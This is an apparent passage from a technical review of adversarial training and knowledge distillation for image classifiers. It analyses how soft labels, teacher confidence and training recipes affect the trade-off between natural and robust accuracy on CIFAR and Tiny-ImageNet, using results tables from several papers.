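| published TRADES, one-hot | 84.92 | 53.08 | 31.84 |
| 1 | 84.51 | 54.38 | 30.13 |
| 2 | 84.96 | 54.90 | 30.06 |
| 3 | 85.48 | 55.03 | 30.45 |
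| 5 | 86.20 | 55.09 | 31.11 |
| 8 | 85.23 | 54.63 | 30.60 |
| 10 | 84.72 | 53.56 | 31.16 |
| 12 | 77.45 | 43.85 | 33.60 |
| 15 | 94.72 | 0.00 | 94.72 |

At temperature 1 the teacher's output is not softened, and a normally trained CIFAR-10 network assigns almost all the probability to one class for nearly every training image. The labels in that row are therefore close to one-hot, yet robust accuracy is already 1.30 points above TRADES, about two thirds of the 2.01 points that LTD gains at temperature 5.

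The training recipe is the most likely source of those 1.30 points. Besides using a different attack, Chen and Lee trained for 120 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, followed the original TRADES settings and trained for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0002. Weight decay is itself a regulariser, since it pulls the weights towards zero.

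The labels could still contribute a little, since even a label of 0.9999 limits the network's confidence and a one-hot label does not. Running Chen and Lee's recipe with the dataset's labels would show whether they do, but their tables don't include that run.

Comparing temperatures 1 and 5 gives a fairer measure of what softening adds. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 0.71 points and natural accuracy by 1.69. The natural gain is uncertain because the temperature table gives 86.20% natural accuracy for temperature 5, the best setting, while the main comparison gives 85.63%. With the lower value, the gain is 1.12 points. Robust accuracy is 55.09% in both tables.

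Without a separate teacher, ADR and temporal ensembling achieved about as much as LTD with TRADES on CIFAR-10, although on a smaller network. A normally trained teacher therefore doesn't seem necessary for whatever LTD's soft labels contribute on this dataset.

The best temperature also looks too high. If the softened labels helped by describing the pictures accurately, a much lower temperature should have worked best. Suppose the teacher gives a clear photograph of a truck a probability of 0.9999 of being a truck and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. At temperature 5, the truck's probability falls to 0.52, whereas the human votes in CIFAR-10H give the correct class an average probability of about 0.96. For the softened label to reach 0.96 at that temperature, the teacher would have to give the nine wrong classes a combined probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

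This evidence has limits. The table can't show precisely which temperature is best, because robust accuracy varies by only 0.19 points between temperatures 2 and 5, less than the usual variation between runs. Softened outputs also keep the order of the wrong classes, which may be useful even when the probabilities are far too soft.

At temperature 15, natural accuracy is as high as after normal training, but AutoAttack succeeds on every picture. Accuracy under the training attack is almost 100%, so the attack no longer produces examples the student can learn from. Chen and Lee call this gradient masking. Keeping the student's temperature fixed removes the cause of masking in defensive distillation, but very soft labels can still cause masking in another way.

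### The weight λ and the missing one-hot curve

Chen and Lee traced a trade-off curve for LTD combined with AWP by varying $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | CIFAR-10 natural (%) | CIFAR-10 robust (%) | CIFAR-100 natural (%) | CIFAR-100 robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.66 | 56.39 | 66.67 | 30.63 |
| 4 | 86.61 | 56.61 | 65.16 | 30.83 |
| 5 | 85.81 | 56.72 | 63.85 | 31.05 |
| 6 | 85.15 | 56.91 | 63.31 | 31.13 |
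| 7 | 84.97 | 56.20 | 63.06 | 30.94 |

Lowering $\lambda$ from 6 to 3 raises LTD's natural accuracy much more than it reduces its robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rises by 2.51 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.52. On CIFAR-100, natural accuracy rises by 3.36 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.50. At $\lambda = 3$, LTD has higher natural and robust accuracy than the published AWP network on both datasets, by 2.30 and 0.22 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.29 and 1.77 points on CIFAR-100.

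The CIFAR-100 column contains another inconsistency. Natural accuracy at $\lambda = 6$ is 63.31% here but 64.32% in the main comparison, though robust accuracy is the same in both. The lower figure gives a natural-robust gap of 32.18 points, still wider than the baseline's 31.52.

Attributing the flat curve to soft labels would require the same sweep with one-hot labels and AWP. The closest substitute is from Cui and colleagues, who tested plain TRADES at two weights with AutoAttack. Lowering the weight from 6 to 1 raised natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.92% to 88.64% and lowered robust accuracy from 52.64% to 48.11%. On CIFAR-100, natural accuracy rose from 56.50% to 62.37% and robust accuracy fell from 26.87% to 22.24%. For each point of natural accuracy gained, robust accuracy fell by 1.22 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.21 and 0.15 for LTD.

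Part of the difference arises because Cui and colleagues went down to a weight of 1, where the curve is steeper. But the ResNet-18 curve of Zhang and colleagues covers a range closer to LTD's, and between weights of 5 and 2 it still loses 0.69 points of robust accuracy, measured with PGD, for each point of natural accuracy gained. AWP might flatten the curve by itself. Even so, the sweep is better evidence for LTD than the comparison at a single setting. It suggests that the teacher's labels mainly allow higher natural accuracy at a given level of robustness, and that the benefit is larger on CIFAR-100.

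### Matching a clean network's logits

Cui and colleagues gave the normal network a larger role. In LTD, the teacher's output is the label for the clean picture. In their method, the clean network's logits are the target for the *perturbed* picture, and the robust network never uses the dataset's label in its own loss. With $z_{\text{rob}}$ and $z_{\text{nat}}$ for the two networks' logits, the loss is

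$$\big\|z_{\text{rob}}(x') - z_{\text{nat}}(x)\big\|^2 + H\big(y,\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{nat}}(x))\big).$$

The first term, a mean squared error, pulls the two sets of logits together. The second trains the clean network on one-hot labels. Both networks learn at the same time, so the clean network also shifts towards logits that the robust one can match. The method, Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (LBGAT), can also include the TRADES penalty. The following AutoAttack results use a WRN-34-10 as the robust network and a much smaller ResNet-18 as the clean one.

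| Method | CIFAR-10 natural (%) | CIFAR-10 robust (%) | CIFAR-10 gap (points) | CIFAR-100 natural (%) | CIFAR-100 robust (%) | CIFAR-100 gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64 | 48.11 | 40.53 | 62.37 | 22.24 | 40.13 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92 | 52.64 | 32.28 | 56.50 | 26.87 | 29.63 |
| LBGAT, penalty weight 0 | 88.22 | 52.86 | 35.36 | 70.03 | 27.05 | 42.98 |
| LBGAT, penalty weight 6 | 81.98 | 53.14 | 28.84 | 60.43 | 29.34 | 31.09 |

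On CIFAR-100, LBGAT without the penalty has 13.53 points more natural accuracy than TRADES at weight 6 and slightly more robust accuracy. A normally trained WRN-34-10 scored 78.76%, so the drop in natural accuracy is 8.73 points with LBGAT, compared with 22.26 with TRADES. The gap between natural and robust accuracy is more than 13 points larger with LBGAT, entirely because its natural accuracy is higher. On CIFAR-10, LBGAT has almost the same natural accuracy as TRADES at weight 1 and 4.75 points more robust accuracy, so it does improve the trade-off.

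Cui and colleagues explain this by the relations between classes. A normal network may make the understandable mistake of confusing a dog with a cat, but an attack can make a robust network confuse a dog with a truck. Training the robust network to match the normal network's logits should discourage the second kind of error.

Their ablations on CIFAR-10 are a partial test, though only against 20-step PGD. Adding a cross-entropy loss on the dataset's labels when training the robust network reduced its robust accuracy from 57.55% to 55.50% and hardly changed its natural accuracy. This fits the claim that one-hot labels do harm. Replacing the squared difference between logits with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between probabilities reduced robust accuracy from 57.55% to 56.10%. The clean network's probabilities for the wrong classes are nearly zero and barely affect the divergence, whereas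 the squared difference weights every class's logit equally. Its 1.45-point advantage may therefore come from information about similar classes.

The gains from distillation may also come from limiting the logits. A network that has to match finite logits can't become arbitrarily confident, regardless of what those logits encode about similarity between classes. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) inserted a bounded function just before the softmax and found that this alone improved adversarial training. But tanh, which is also bounded, did not help in the same way, so small logits are not sufficient, and the paper does not establish why they help. The PGD results may also exaggerate the differences between methods, since LBGAT's lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 shrank from 0.94 points under PGD to 0.22 under AutoAttack.

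A more accurate teacher did not give a more robust student. Cui and colleagues also tried a fixed teacher, an ensemble of two normally trained networks. On CIFAR-100 the student reached 71.27% natural accuracy and 28.70% against PGD, compared with 70.03% and 33.01% when the teacher was a ResNet-18 trained jointly with the student. The comparison isn't clean because the teachers differ in architecture. Still, the four-point gain in robust accuracy from letting the teacher adapt to the student suggests that robustness doesn't depend mainly on how accurately the targets describe the images.

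The size of the gain on CIFAR-100 is hard to explain by the softness of the labels alone. In the earlier experiments, self-made soft labels raised natural accuracy on that dataset by less than two points. The normally trained teacher appears to supply something those labels lack, but testing this directly would require shuffling its logits among images of the same class.

### Hard labels from a normal network

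Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT) in 2021, which uses a normally trained network but doesn't soften the labels. It starts from the observation that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from some images than is needed to resist the attack. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also found an excessive margin in the directions that attacks take, and describes it as a partial cause of the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy.

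HAT adds "helper" pictures, which continue the adversarial perturbation beyond the permitted limit. It labels each one with the class that a normally trained network assigns to the attacked picture. Suppose an attack changes a picture of a cat by 8 steps and the normal network classifies the result as "dog". The attacked picture keeps the label "cat", while a copy changed by 16 steps in the same direction gets the label "dog", so the class boundary has to lie between them.

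The helper labels are one-hot, so softness can't explain any benefit. They are also often wrong by human standards, since a cat altered by 16 steps usually still looks like a cat. The normal network contributes the location of a boundary that suits clean pictures, rather than a more truthful description of ambiguous ones.

Existing remedies for robust overfitting tend to lower clean accuracy further. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) report that adding helper examples to these remedies raised clean accuracy without reducing robust accuracy. *Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* uses a teacher to adjust the margin for each training example, and reports a better trade-off than existing defences. Both results suggest that overly wide margins cause part of the drop in clean accuracy. This agrees with Wang, Ye and colleagues' finding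 that weaker attacks near the boundary recover natural accuracy.

### One clean and one robust teacher

Two-teacher methods combine a normal network with an adversarially trained one. In balanced multi-teacher adversarial distillation, or B-MTARD, which Zhao, Wang and Wei published in 2024, the clean teacher labels the clean picture and the robust teacher labels the perturbed copy:

$$w_{\text{nat}}\,H\big(p^{\text{clean}}(x),\, f(x)\big) + w_{\text{adv}}\,H\big(p^{\text{robust}}(x'),\, f(x')\big).$$

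The method adjusts the two weights during training so that the student learns from both teachers at a similar pace. It also adjusts each teacher's temperature in small steps, lowering it when the teacher's output has higher entropy than the student's and raising it when the entropy is lower. How soft the labels are therefore depends on the student's current confidence, not on how ambiguous the images are.

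Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) compared B-MTARD with two methods of their own in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*. Both build on information bottleneck distillation (IBD), in which a student matches the soft labels and internal features of a robust teacher. The "double" version instead takes the labels for clean pictures from a normally trained teacher, and the "joint" version also matches that teacher's features. In all three, $\alpha$ is the weight on perturbed pictures relative to clean ones. The table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for a pre-activation ResNet-18.

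| Method | $\alpha$ | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural-robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | – | 83.51 | 49.75 | 33.76 |
| B-MTARD | – | 89.52 | 45.12 | 44.40 |
| IBD, robust teacher only | 0.90 | 83.62 | 51.78 | 31.84 |
| IBD, robust teacher only | 0.85 | 83.65 | 52.07 | 31.58 |
| Double, both teachers | 0.90 | 84.08 | 51.69 | 32.39 |
| Joint, both teachers | 0.90 | 84.02 | 51.89 | 32.13 |

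B-MTARD has six points more natural accuracy than TRADES and 4.63 points less robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 50.91% against PGD and almost six points lower against AutoAttack, while the drop for TRADES was 3.58 points. When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's balancing rules to the joint method, natural accuracy rose to 86.77% and robust accuracy fell to 47.14%. Much of B-MTARD's high natural accuracy may therefore come from giving clean images more weight, which doesn't require better labels.

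The second teacher in the double and joint methods adds little. Takahashi and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of natural and robust accuracy, which is low if either accuracy is low. The joint method scores 64.16, and the single-teacher baseline scores 63.96 at the same $\alpha$. But the baseline scores 64.19 at $\alpha = 0.85$, so a small change to $\alpha$ improves the score as much as adding a second teacher. The second teacher also makes training take about one and a half times as long. On CIFAR-100, the joint method's natural accuracy is 1.17 points higher than the baseline's and its robust accuracy is 0.25 points lower, which again widens the gap.

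The clean teacher also helped larger students more. For a student with 21 million parameters, the joint method raised natural accuracy by 1.15 points over the baseline and lowered robust accuracy by 0.16 points. For a student with one million parameters, it raised natural accuracy by 0.69 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.74 points. A small network apparently has less capacity to learn from two teachers whose outputs conflict.

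One of these comparisons nearly separates the effect of soft labels from the effect of the teacher's knowledge. With the same regularisation settings, the double method differs from the baseline only in which teacher labels the clean pictures. Switching from the robust teacher to the normal one raised natural accuracy from 83.25% to 84.08% and lowered robust accuracy from 51.81% to 51.69%. Normal networks are more confident than robust ones, so the new labels were almost certainly sharper, and the gain in natural accuracy therefore didn't come from softening. It may come from the normal teacher's greater accuracy, but that teacher's labels for its own training pictures are close to one-hot, so the dataset's original labels might have worked just as well.

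## When does distillation from a robust teacher help, and when does it fail?

The teacher can also be adversarially trained. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum et al., 2019) compared the two kinds of teacher on CIFAR-10. A normally trained ResNet-18 had 94.75% natural accuracy but no robust accuracy against 20-step PGD, and its students were not robust either. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 76.54% natural and 44.46% robust accuracy, and its students acquired most of that robustness even when trained only on clean images. Both teachers' labels were soft, so something else in the robust teacher's labels evidently made its students robust.

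Practitioners usually distill from a robust teacher to transfer a large network's robustness to one small enough for cheap hardware. Distillation experiments also help test whether one-hot labels explain the gap between natural and robust accuracy, because researchers can keep the student fixed and change the source of its soft labels.

### How the methods use the teacher

Goldblum and colleagues' main method, ARD, trains the student on attacked images. Later methods changed the target and the attack. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) gives the losses as follows, where $s$ is the student's output, $t$ is the teacher's and $x'$ is the perturbed image.

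| Method | The training attack maximises | The student minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | $H(y, s(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x)\,\Vert\,s(x'))$ |
| RSLAD | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x)\,\Vert\,s(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x)\,\Vert\,s(x'))$ |
| AdaAD | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x')\,\Vert\,s(x'))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(t(x')\,\Vert\,s(x'))$ |

In this form, ARD uses the one-hot label $y$ only to choose the perturbation. RSLAD removes it from that step too, so the dataset's label appears nowhere in the loss. Both methods still give the perturbed copy the soft label of the clean image. AdaAD has the teacher label the perturbed copy directly, which could in principle correct a label that the perturbation has made wrong.

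Two other methods adjust how much the student learns from the teacher. IAD reduces the teacher's influence on attacked pictures where the teacher seems unreliable. IGDM adds a loss term that trains the student's outputs to change in the same way as the teacher's when the picture changes. The experiments below combine IGDM with AdaAD.

### Gains over adversarial training

*DARD* (Zou, Zhang et al., 2025), a recent variant, reports roughly typical gains. It trained a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-56 teacher and tested it with AutoAttack.

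| Dataset | Method | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Natural-robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 81.33 | 46.63 | 34.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | ARD | 84.01 | 45.78 | 38.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | DARD | 83.56 | 47.75 | 35.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial training | 58.59 | 20.85 | 37.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | ARD | 59.50 | 21.54 | 37.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | DARD | 61.13 | 23.44 | 37.69 |

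A normally trained ResNet-18 reached 93.49% on CIFAR-10 and 75.01% on CIFAR-100. Relative to those figures, DARD reduces the drop in natural accuracy from 12.16 to 9.93 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.42 to 13.88 points on CIFAR-100. The gap between natural and robust accuracy widens by about a point on CIFAR-10 and hardly changes on CIFAR-100.

These gains may not come from the soft labels. DARD also replaces the training attack with one that focuses first on correctly classified pictures and later gives more weight to misclassified ones. The loss Zou and colleagues use still includes a cross-entropy with the one-hot label on the clean picture, although they describe soft labels as replacing one-hot labels.

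### More robust teachers, less robust students

Lee and Chung tested whether a more robust teacher produces a more robust student, using 15 teachers from RobustBench and six methods, the five above and AKD. The student was always a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With TRADES and no teacher, it had 46.46% robust accuracy. The table shows seven of the teachers, including a WRN-70-16 from Rebuffi and colleagues and two networks that Chen and Lee trained with LTD. Both accuracies are against AutoAttack, and the last column is explained below.

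| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy (%) | Students' mean robust accuracy (%) | Transferable pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 43.17 | 19.9 |
| Wang, WRN-70-16 | 70.69 | 46.40 | 36.6 |
| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.20 | 67.7 |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 42.05 | 14.9 |
| Carmon, WRN-28-10 | 59.53 | 48.50 | 64.5 |
| LTD, WRN-34-20 | 57.71 | 50.34 | 92.6 |
| LTD, WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 51.87 | 98.1 |

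The smaller LTD network was the second least robust of the 15 teachers, but its students were the most robust. The students of the CIFAR-10 leader were 8.70 points less robust than the smaller LTD network's students, and less robust than a network trained by TRADES without a teacher.

The RSLAD paper reports that very strong teachers stop helping, and attributes this to students being too small to imitate them. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the students of the two WRN-70-16 teachers in the table differ in robustness by almost four points, and those of the two WRN-28-10 teachers by more than six.

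The teachers that failed gave more confident, low-entropy outputs on images perturbed to fool the student, and their students overfitted badly. Under RSLAD, the student's accuracy against PGD fell by 7.01 points from its peak to the end of training with Gowal's WRN-28-10 as the teacher, and by 0.15 points with the smaller LTD teacher. Lee and Chung also trained students on different halves of the training set and measured how much their outputs disagreed under attack. The disagreement was about fifty times as large with the Gowal teacher as with the LTD teacher (0.3058 against 0.0059), which suggests that the Gowal teacher's students depended much more on the particular images they were trained on.

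To change confidence without changing the teacher, Lee and Chung mixed the one-hot label into the outputs of the Rebuffi teacher:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,t(x) + \alpha\,y .$$

The disagreement between students rose steadily with $\alpha$, and robust overfitting increased with it. This is among the most direct evidence that one-hot labels harm robustness, since everything else stayed the same. But a larger $\alpha$ also reduces any information the teacher's output provides about similar classes, so the test doesn't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of that information.

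Lee and Chung themselves put more emphasis on whether the student's adversarial examples also affect the teacher. Let $\delta_s$ be the perturbation that attacks the student and $\delta_t$ the one that attacks the teacher. A picture is a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_s)\,\Vert\,t(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(t(x+\delta_s)\,\Vert\,t(x+\delta_t)\big),$$

that is, if the teacher's output under the student's attack is at least as close to its output under its own attack as to its output for the clean picture. If few pictures transfer, the teacher remains certain on pictures that defeat the student, and its labels there are almost one-hot.

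The share of transferable pictures correlates with the students' robustness across the 15 teachers, but the effect was small in a direct test. Lee and Chung trained a student with the Bartoldson teacher for 90 epochs on the full training set, then continued training on either part or all of it. The student finished with 44.00% robust accuracy when they kept only the 4,839 transferable pictures, 43.05% with only the other 45,161, and 44.42% with the full set. Each transferable picture therefore contributed more to robust accuracy on average, but using them alone lowered natural accuracy from 84.28% to 80.70%.

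### Weighting by entropy and averaging the weights

Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, keeps every image but multiplies each one's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output for the attacked copy, so images on which the teacher is certain have almost no influence. A variant, SAAD-C, also distills on clean images, mainly those that the weighting suppresses.

SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later epochs, so a fair comparison has to use weight averaging for the other methods too. The table shows results with this averaging for every method, using a ResNet-18 student and the Gowal WRN-28-10 as teacher.

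| Method | Natural (%) | Robust (%) | Natural, with averaging (%) | Robust, with averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 84.27 | 40.85 | – | – |
| ARD | 84.39 | 40.79 | 85.33 | 46.12 |
| RSLAD | 83.83 | 40.57 | 84.74 | 46.60 |
| AdaAD | 85.04 | 43.27 | 86.11 | 46.19 |
| IGDM | 85.67 | 44.76 | 86.09 | 48.18 |
| SAAD | – | – | 83.69 | 50.35 |
| SAAD-C | – | – | 86.39 | 49.72 |

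Without averaging, ARD and RSLAD trained on this teacher's soft labels do no better than plain adversarial training on one-hot labels. The robust accuracies of all three methods are within 0.3 points of each other.

Averaging the weights raises the robust accuracy of ARD and RSLAD by more than five points without changing the labels. It also accounts for 3.42 of the 5.59 points by which SAAD beats plain IGDM. SAAD gains the remaining 2.17 points but loses 2.40 points of natural accuracy. SAAD-C balances natural and robust accuracy better, with 0.30 points more natural and 1.54 points more robust accuracy than IGDM with averaging.

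With the larger LTD network as teacher, the weighting hardly matters. IGDM reaches 85.31% natural and 52.55% robust accuracy, and SAAD reaches 85.78% and 52.69%. Wu and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet-18 reached 82.95% and 50.10% with TRADES. Distillation from a suitable robust teacher therefore seems to add about two and a half points to both accuracies on CIFAR-10, which reduces the drop in natural accuracy but leaves the gap between the two almost unchanged.

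The gains in natural accuracy are much larger on Tiny-ImageNet. A pre-activation ResNet-18 reached 45.71% natural and 10.91% robust accuracy with plain adversarial training. It reached 57.26% and 22.11% when distilled with AdaAD from Wang, Pang and colleagues' WRN-28-10. Early stopping would probably have recovered much of the difference in robust accuracy, since Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 18.06% on this dataset. But that model's natural accuracy was only 45.87%, so early stopping can't explain the gain of more than 11 points in natural accuracy.

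Lee and Chung classify this teacher as ineffective, meaning that its students do worse than TRADES. Yet on Tiny-ImageNet, all six earlier methods beat the TRADES baseline when they used this teacher. A confident teacher can evidently still help, perhaps because it was trained on more data than the student and passes on some of what it learned.

### Training pictures that no network learns robustly

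Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, try to explain why confidence does harm. They first trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and saved it twice, at its peak robust accuracy and at the end of training, after it had overfitted. A new ResNet-18 distilled from the early version hardly overfitted, while one distilled from the late version overfitted severely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had already reported that early or well-generalised teachers reduce overfitting.

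Lee and Chung suspected that certain training images were responsible. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six setups: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers. They took each network at its peak robust accuracy and attacked all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD. They called an image robustly unlearnable for that architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly.

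| Architecture | Wrong in all 60 networks | Right in all 60 networks | Wrong in all 10, plain adversarial training | Wrong in all 10, ARD with LTD teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

The unlearnable set makes up 18% of the training pictures for the smallest network and 3% for the largest. Lee and Chung conclude that it reflects the limits of the network and not a defect in the data. They found such sets on other datasets too, including 6,867 pictures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and 25,391 of the 100,000 on Tiny-ImageNet. (The CIFAR-100 figures for WRN-34-10 are identical to those for CIFAR-10, which looks like a copying error.)

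### A model with two features

The theory has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each picture is modeled as several patches. One patch contains a signal that reveals the class, and the others contain random noise. The signal is $y$ times a feature, which is $\mathbf{u}$ in learnable pictures and $\mathbf{v}$ in unlearnable ones. The student's weights always stay at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$, so $\mathbf{v}$ has no effect on its output. This constraint represents a small network that can't compute some of the features a large one can.

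Both teachers in the model are robust and confident on learnable pictures. The "bad" teacher also uses $\mathbf{v}$ and is confident on the unlearnable pictures. The "good" teacher doesn't use $\mathbf{v}$ and gives each class a probability of 0.5 on those pictures.

The gradient shows why this matters. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the correct class, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's lead for that class is $p - q$. Early in training, the student gives an unlearnable picture a $p$ of about 0.5, because the signal doesn't affect its output. The three kinds of label then have different effects:

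- With a one-hot label, $q = 1$ and the derivative is −0.5, so training keeps trying to raise the lead.
- With the bad teacher, $q$ is almost 1 and the derivative is practically the same.
- With the good teacher, $q = 0.5$ and the derivative is about zero, so the picture has almost no influence.

When the derivative stays at −0.5, the student can reduce its loss on the picture only by memorising the noise in the other patches. An attacker can then add the same noise pattern to a new picture and outweigh the signal the student has learned correctly.

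Lee and Chung prove that the student learns $\mathbf{u}$ in every case. But if the training set contains even a handful of unlearnable pictures, a student trained with one-hot labels or the bad teacher has a robust error of at least about one half on new learnable pictures. With the good teacher, the robust error approaches zero, even when training continues well past the point where the other students have memorised noise. One-hot labels work equally well if the training set contains no unlearnable pictures.

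The theorem needs conditions that real training doesn't meet. The number of values in a patch must grow at least roughly with the square of the number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but a whole image has only 3,072 values. The theorem also assumes that the attack can change only the signal during training but can change the noise patches as well at test time, so the student is never trained against the attack that defeats it. Lee and Chung regard the restricted attack as an idealisation that makes the failure more striking, but it could equally make the failure easier to produce. A simulation with 200 images and 100 values per patch still showed the predicted pattern, although it was far from the required proportions.

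The theory also doesn't cover the paper's self-distillation experiment, because a ResNet-18 student can represent any features that a ResNet-18 teacher uses. The overfitted teacher must have become confident by memorising its training images, and it was still a bad teacher. Confidence on hard images seems to be what makes a teacher bad, whatever causes that confidence.

### Five methods with two teachers

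Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one on real pictures. The confident teacher, Gowal's WRN-70-16, had an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable pictures under attack. The uncertain teacher, the larger LTD network, had an entropy of 1.882, out of a maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. All results are for the last epoch, and the student appears to be a ResNet-18, as in their other distillation experiments.

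| Method | Natural, confident teacher (%) | Natural, uncertain teacher (%) | Robust, confident teacher (%) | Robust, uncertain teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.26 | 85.26 | 40.07 | 49.62 |
| IAD | 84.41 | 84.83 | 40.49 | 48.66 |
| RSLAD | 84.37 | 84.44 | 38.40 | 49.86 |
| AdaAD | 84.10 | 85.69 | 40.51 | 52.08 |
| IGDM | 84.50 | 85.26 | 43.91 | 52.73 |
| Average | 84.33 | 85.10 | 40.68 | 50.59 |

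Replacing the confident teacher with the uncertain one raised robust accuracy by 9.91 points on average and natural accuracy by only 0.77, narrowing the gap between them from 43.65 to 34.51 points. The teacher also mattered more than the method, since even the best method with the confident teacher was less robust than the worst with the uncertain one.

Early stopping would remove much of this difference. Accuracy against twenty steps of PGD fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 with the uncertain one. Adding these drops to the final accuracies gives peaks of about 49.7% and 55.5%, which reduces the uncertain teacher's advantage from 12.5 points to just under six.

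Whether the confident teacher is better than no teacher depends on the baseline. In Lee and Chung's earlier paper, plain adversarial training ended with 84.27% natural and 40.85% AutoAttack accuracy, almost exactly the averages for the confident teacher's students, but those runs used a larger weight decay. For plain adversarial training, the 2026 paper gives only the shares of test pictures classified correctly against PGD at its peak and at the end. These shares imply that accuracy fell from 44.57% to 37.66%. The confident teacher's students ended with an average of 42.46%, so even this teacher helps by almost five points on that baseline.

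The same shares show why natural accuracy hardly changes. Between the peak and the end of plain adversarial training, 10.21% of the test pictures went from robust to vulnerable. The final network still classified more than 95% of these pictures correctly without an attack, because overfitting had moved the decision boundary close to most of them but not past them.

The two teachers differ in architecture and training data as well as in entropy, so this comparison alone can't show that entropy is responsible. A comparison of 19 teachers gives better evidence. The teachers' entropy on the unlearnable images had a correlation of more than 0.9 with their students' robustness, while the teachers' own robust accuracy did not predict it. Measuring this entropy is a practical way to choose a teacher, because a single adversarially trained network can approximately identify the unlearnable set.

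The effect also depends on attack strength. With four teachers compared at 8/255, the students' robust accuracy ranged from 41.85% to 55.47%, in the order of the teachers' entropy. At 2/255, where the unlearnable set almost disappears, it varied by less than two percentage points.

### Ambiguous pictures or small networks?

These results support part of the case against one-hot labels, since certainty about some training pictures makes a network less robust. Chen and Lee argue that such pictures are ambiguous, so the certainty is false. But in the two-feature model, the class of every picture is certain, so the one-hot label is correct. The label that helps, (0.5, 0.5), misdescribes the picture but matches how much the student can tell from the features available to it.

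A test with random labels favours this second account. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable pictures and trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. The network fitted nearly all the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with the original labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable pictures did serious harm. If the unlearnable pictures hurt robustness because their labels were slightly wrong, shuffling them should have hurt it more.

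The shrinking of the unlearnable set in larger networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the set consists of training pictures, which a large network may get right by memorising them. With an LTD teacher, which doesn't push its students to fit hard pictures, the number of pictures that all ten students got wrong fell only from 11,926 to 9,682 between the smallest and largest architectures. Large networks also agree less with one another. The set of pictures that all 60 networks get right is smaller for the WRN-34-10 than for the ResNet-18. Some of the fall in the number they all get wrong may therefore reflect disagreement rather than greater ability.

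A similar doubt remains with weaker attacks. At 2/255, only 38 pictures were misclassified by all 60 ResNet-18 networks, but 3,898 were misclassified by all ten students of the LTD teacher. Mislabelled and ambiguous pictures could well be common among those 3,898, but Lee and Chung did not compare their sets with human judgements, so the proportion is unknown.

Even so, the uncertain teacher is far less certain than people are. Its entropy on the unlearnable pictures is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human votes on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures average 0.075. People should disagree more about hard pictures under attack than about average clean ones, but they could still recognise most of the attacked pictures that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network. A teacher that reproduced human uncertainty exactly would probably be confident on many of the unlearnable pictures, and by this account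 it would teach a small network little better than one-hot labels do.
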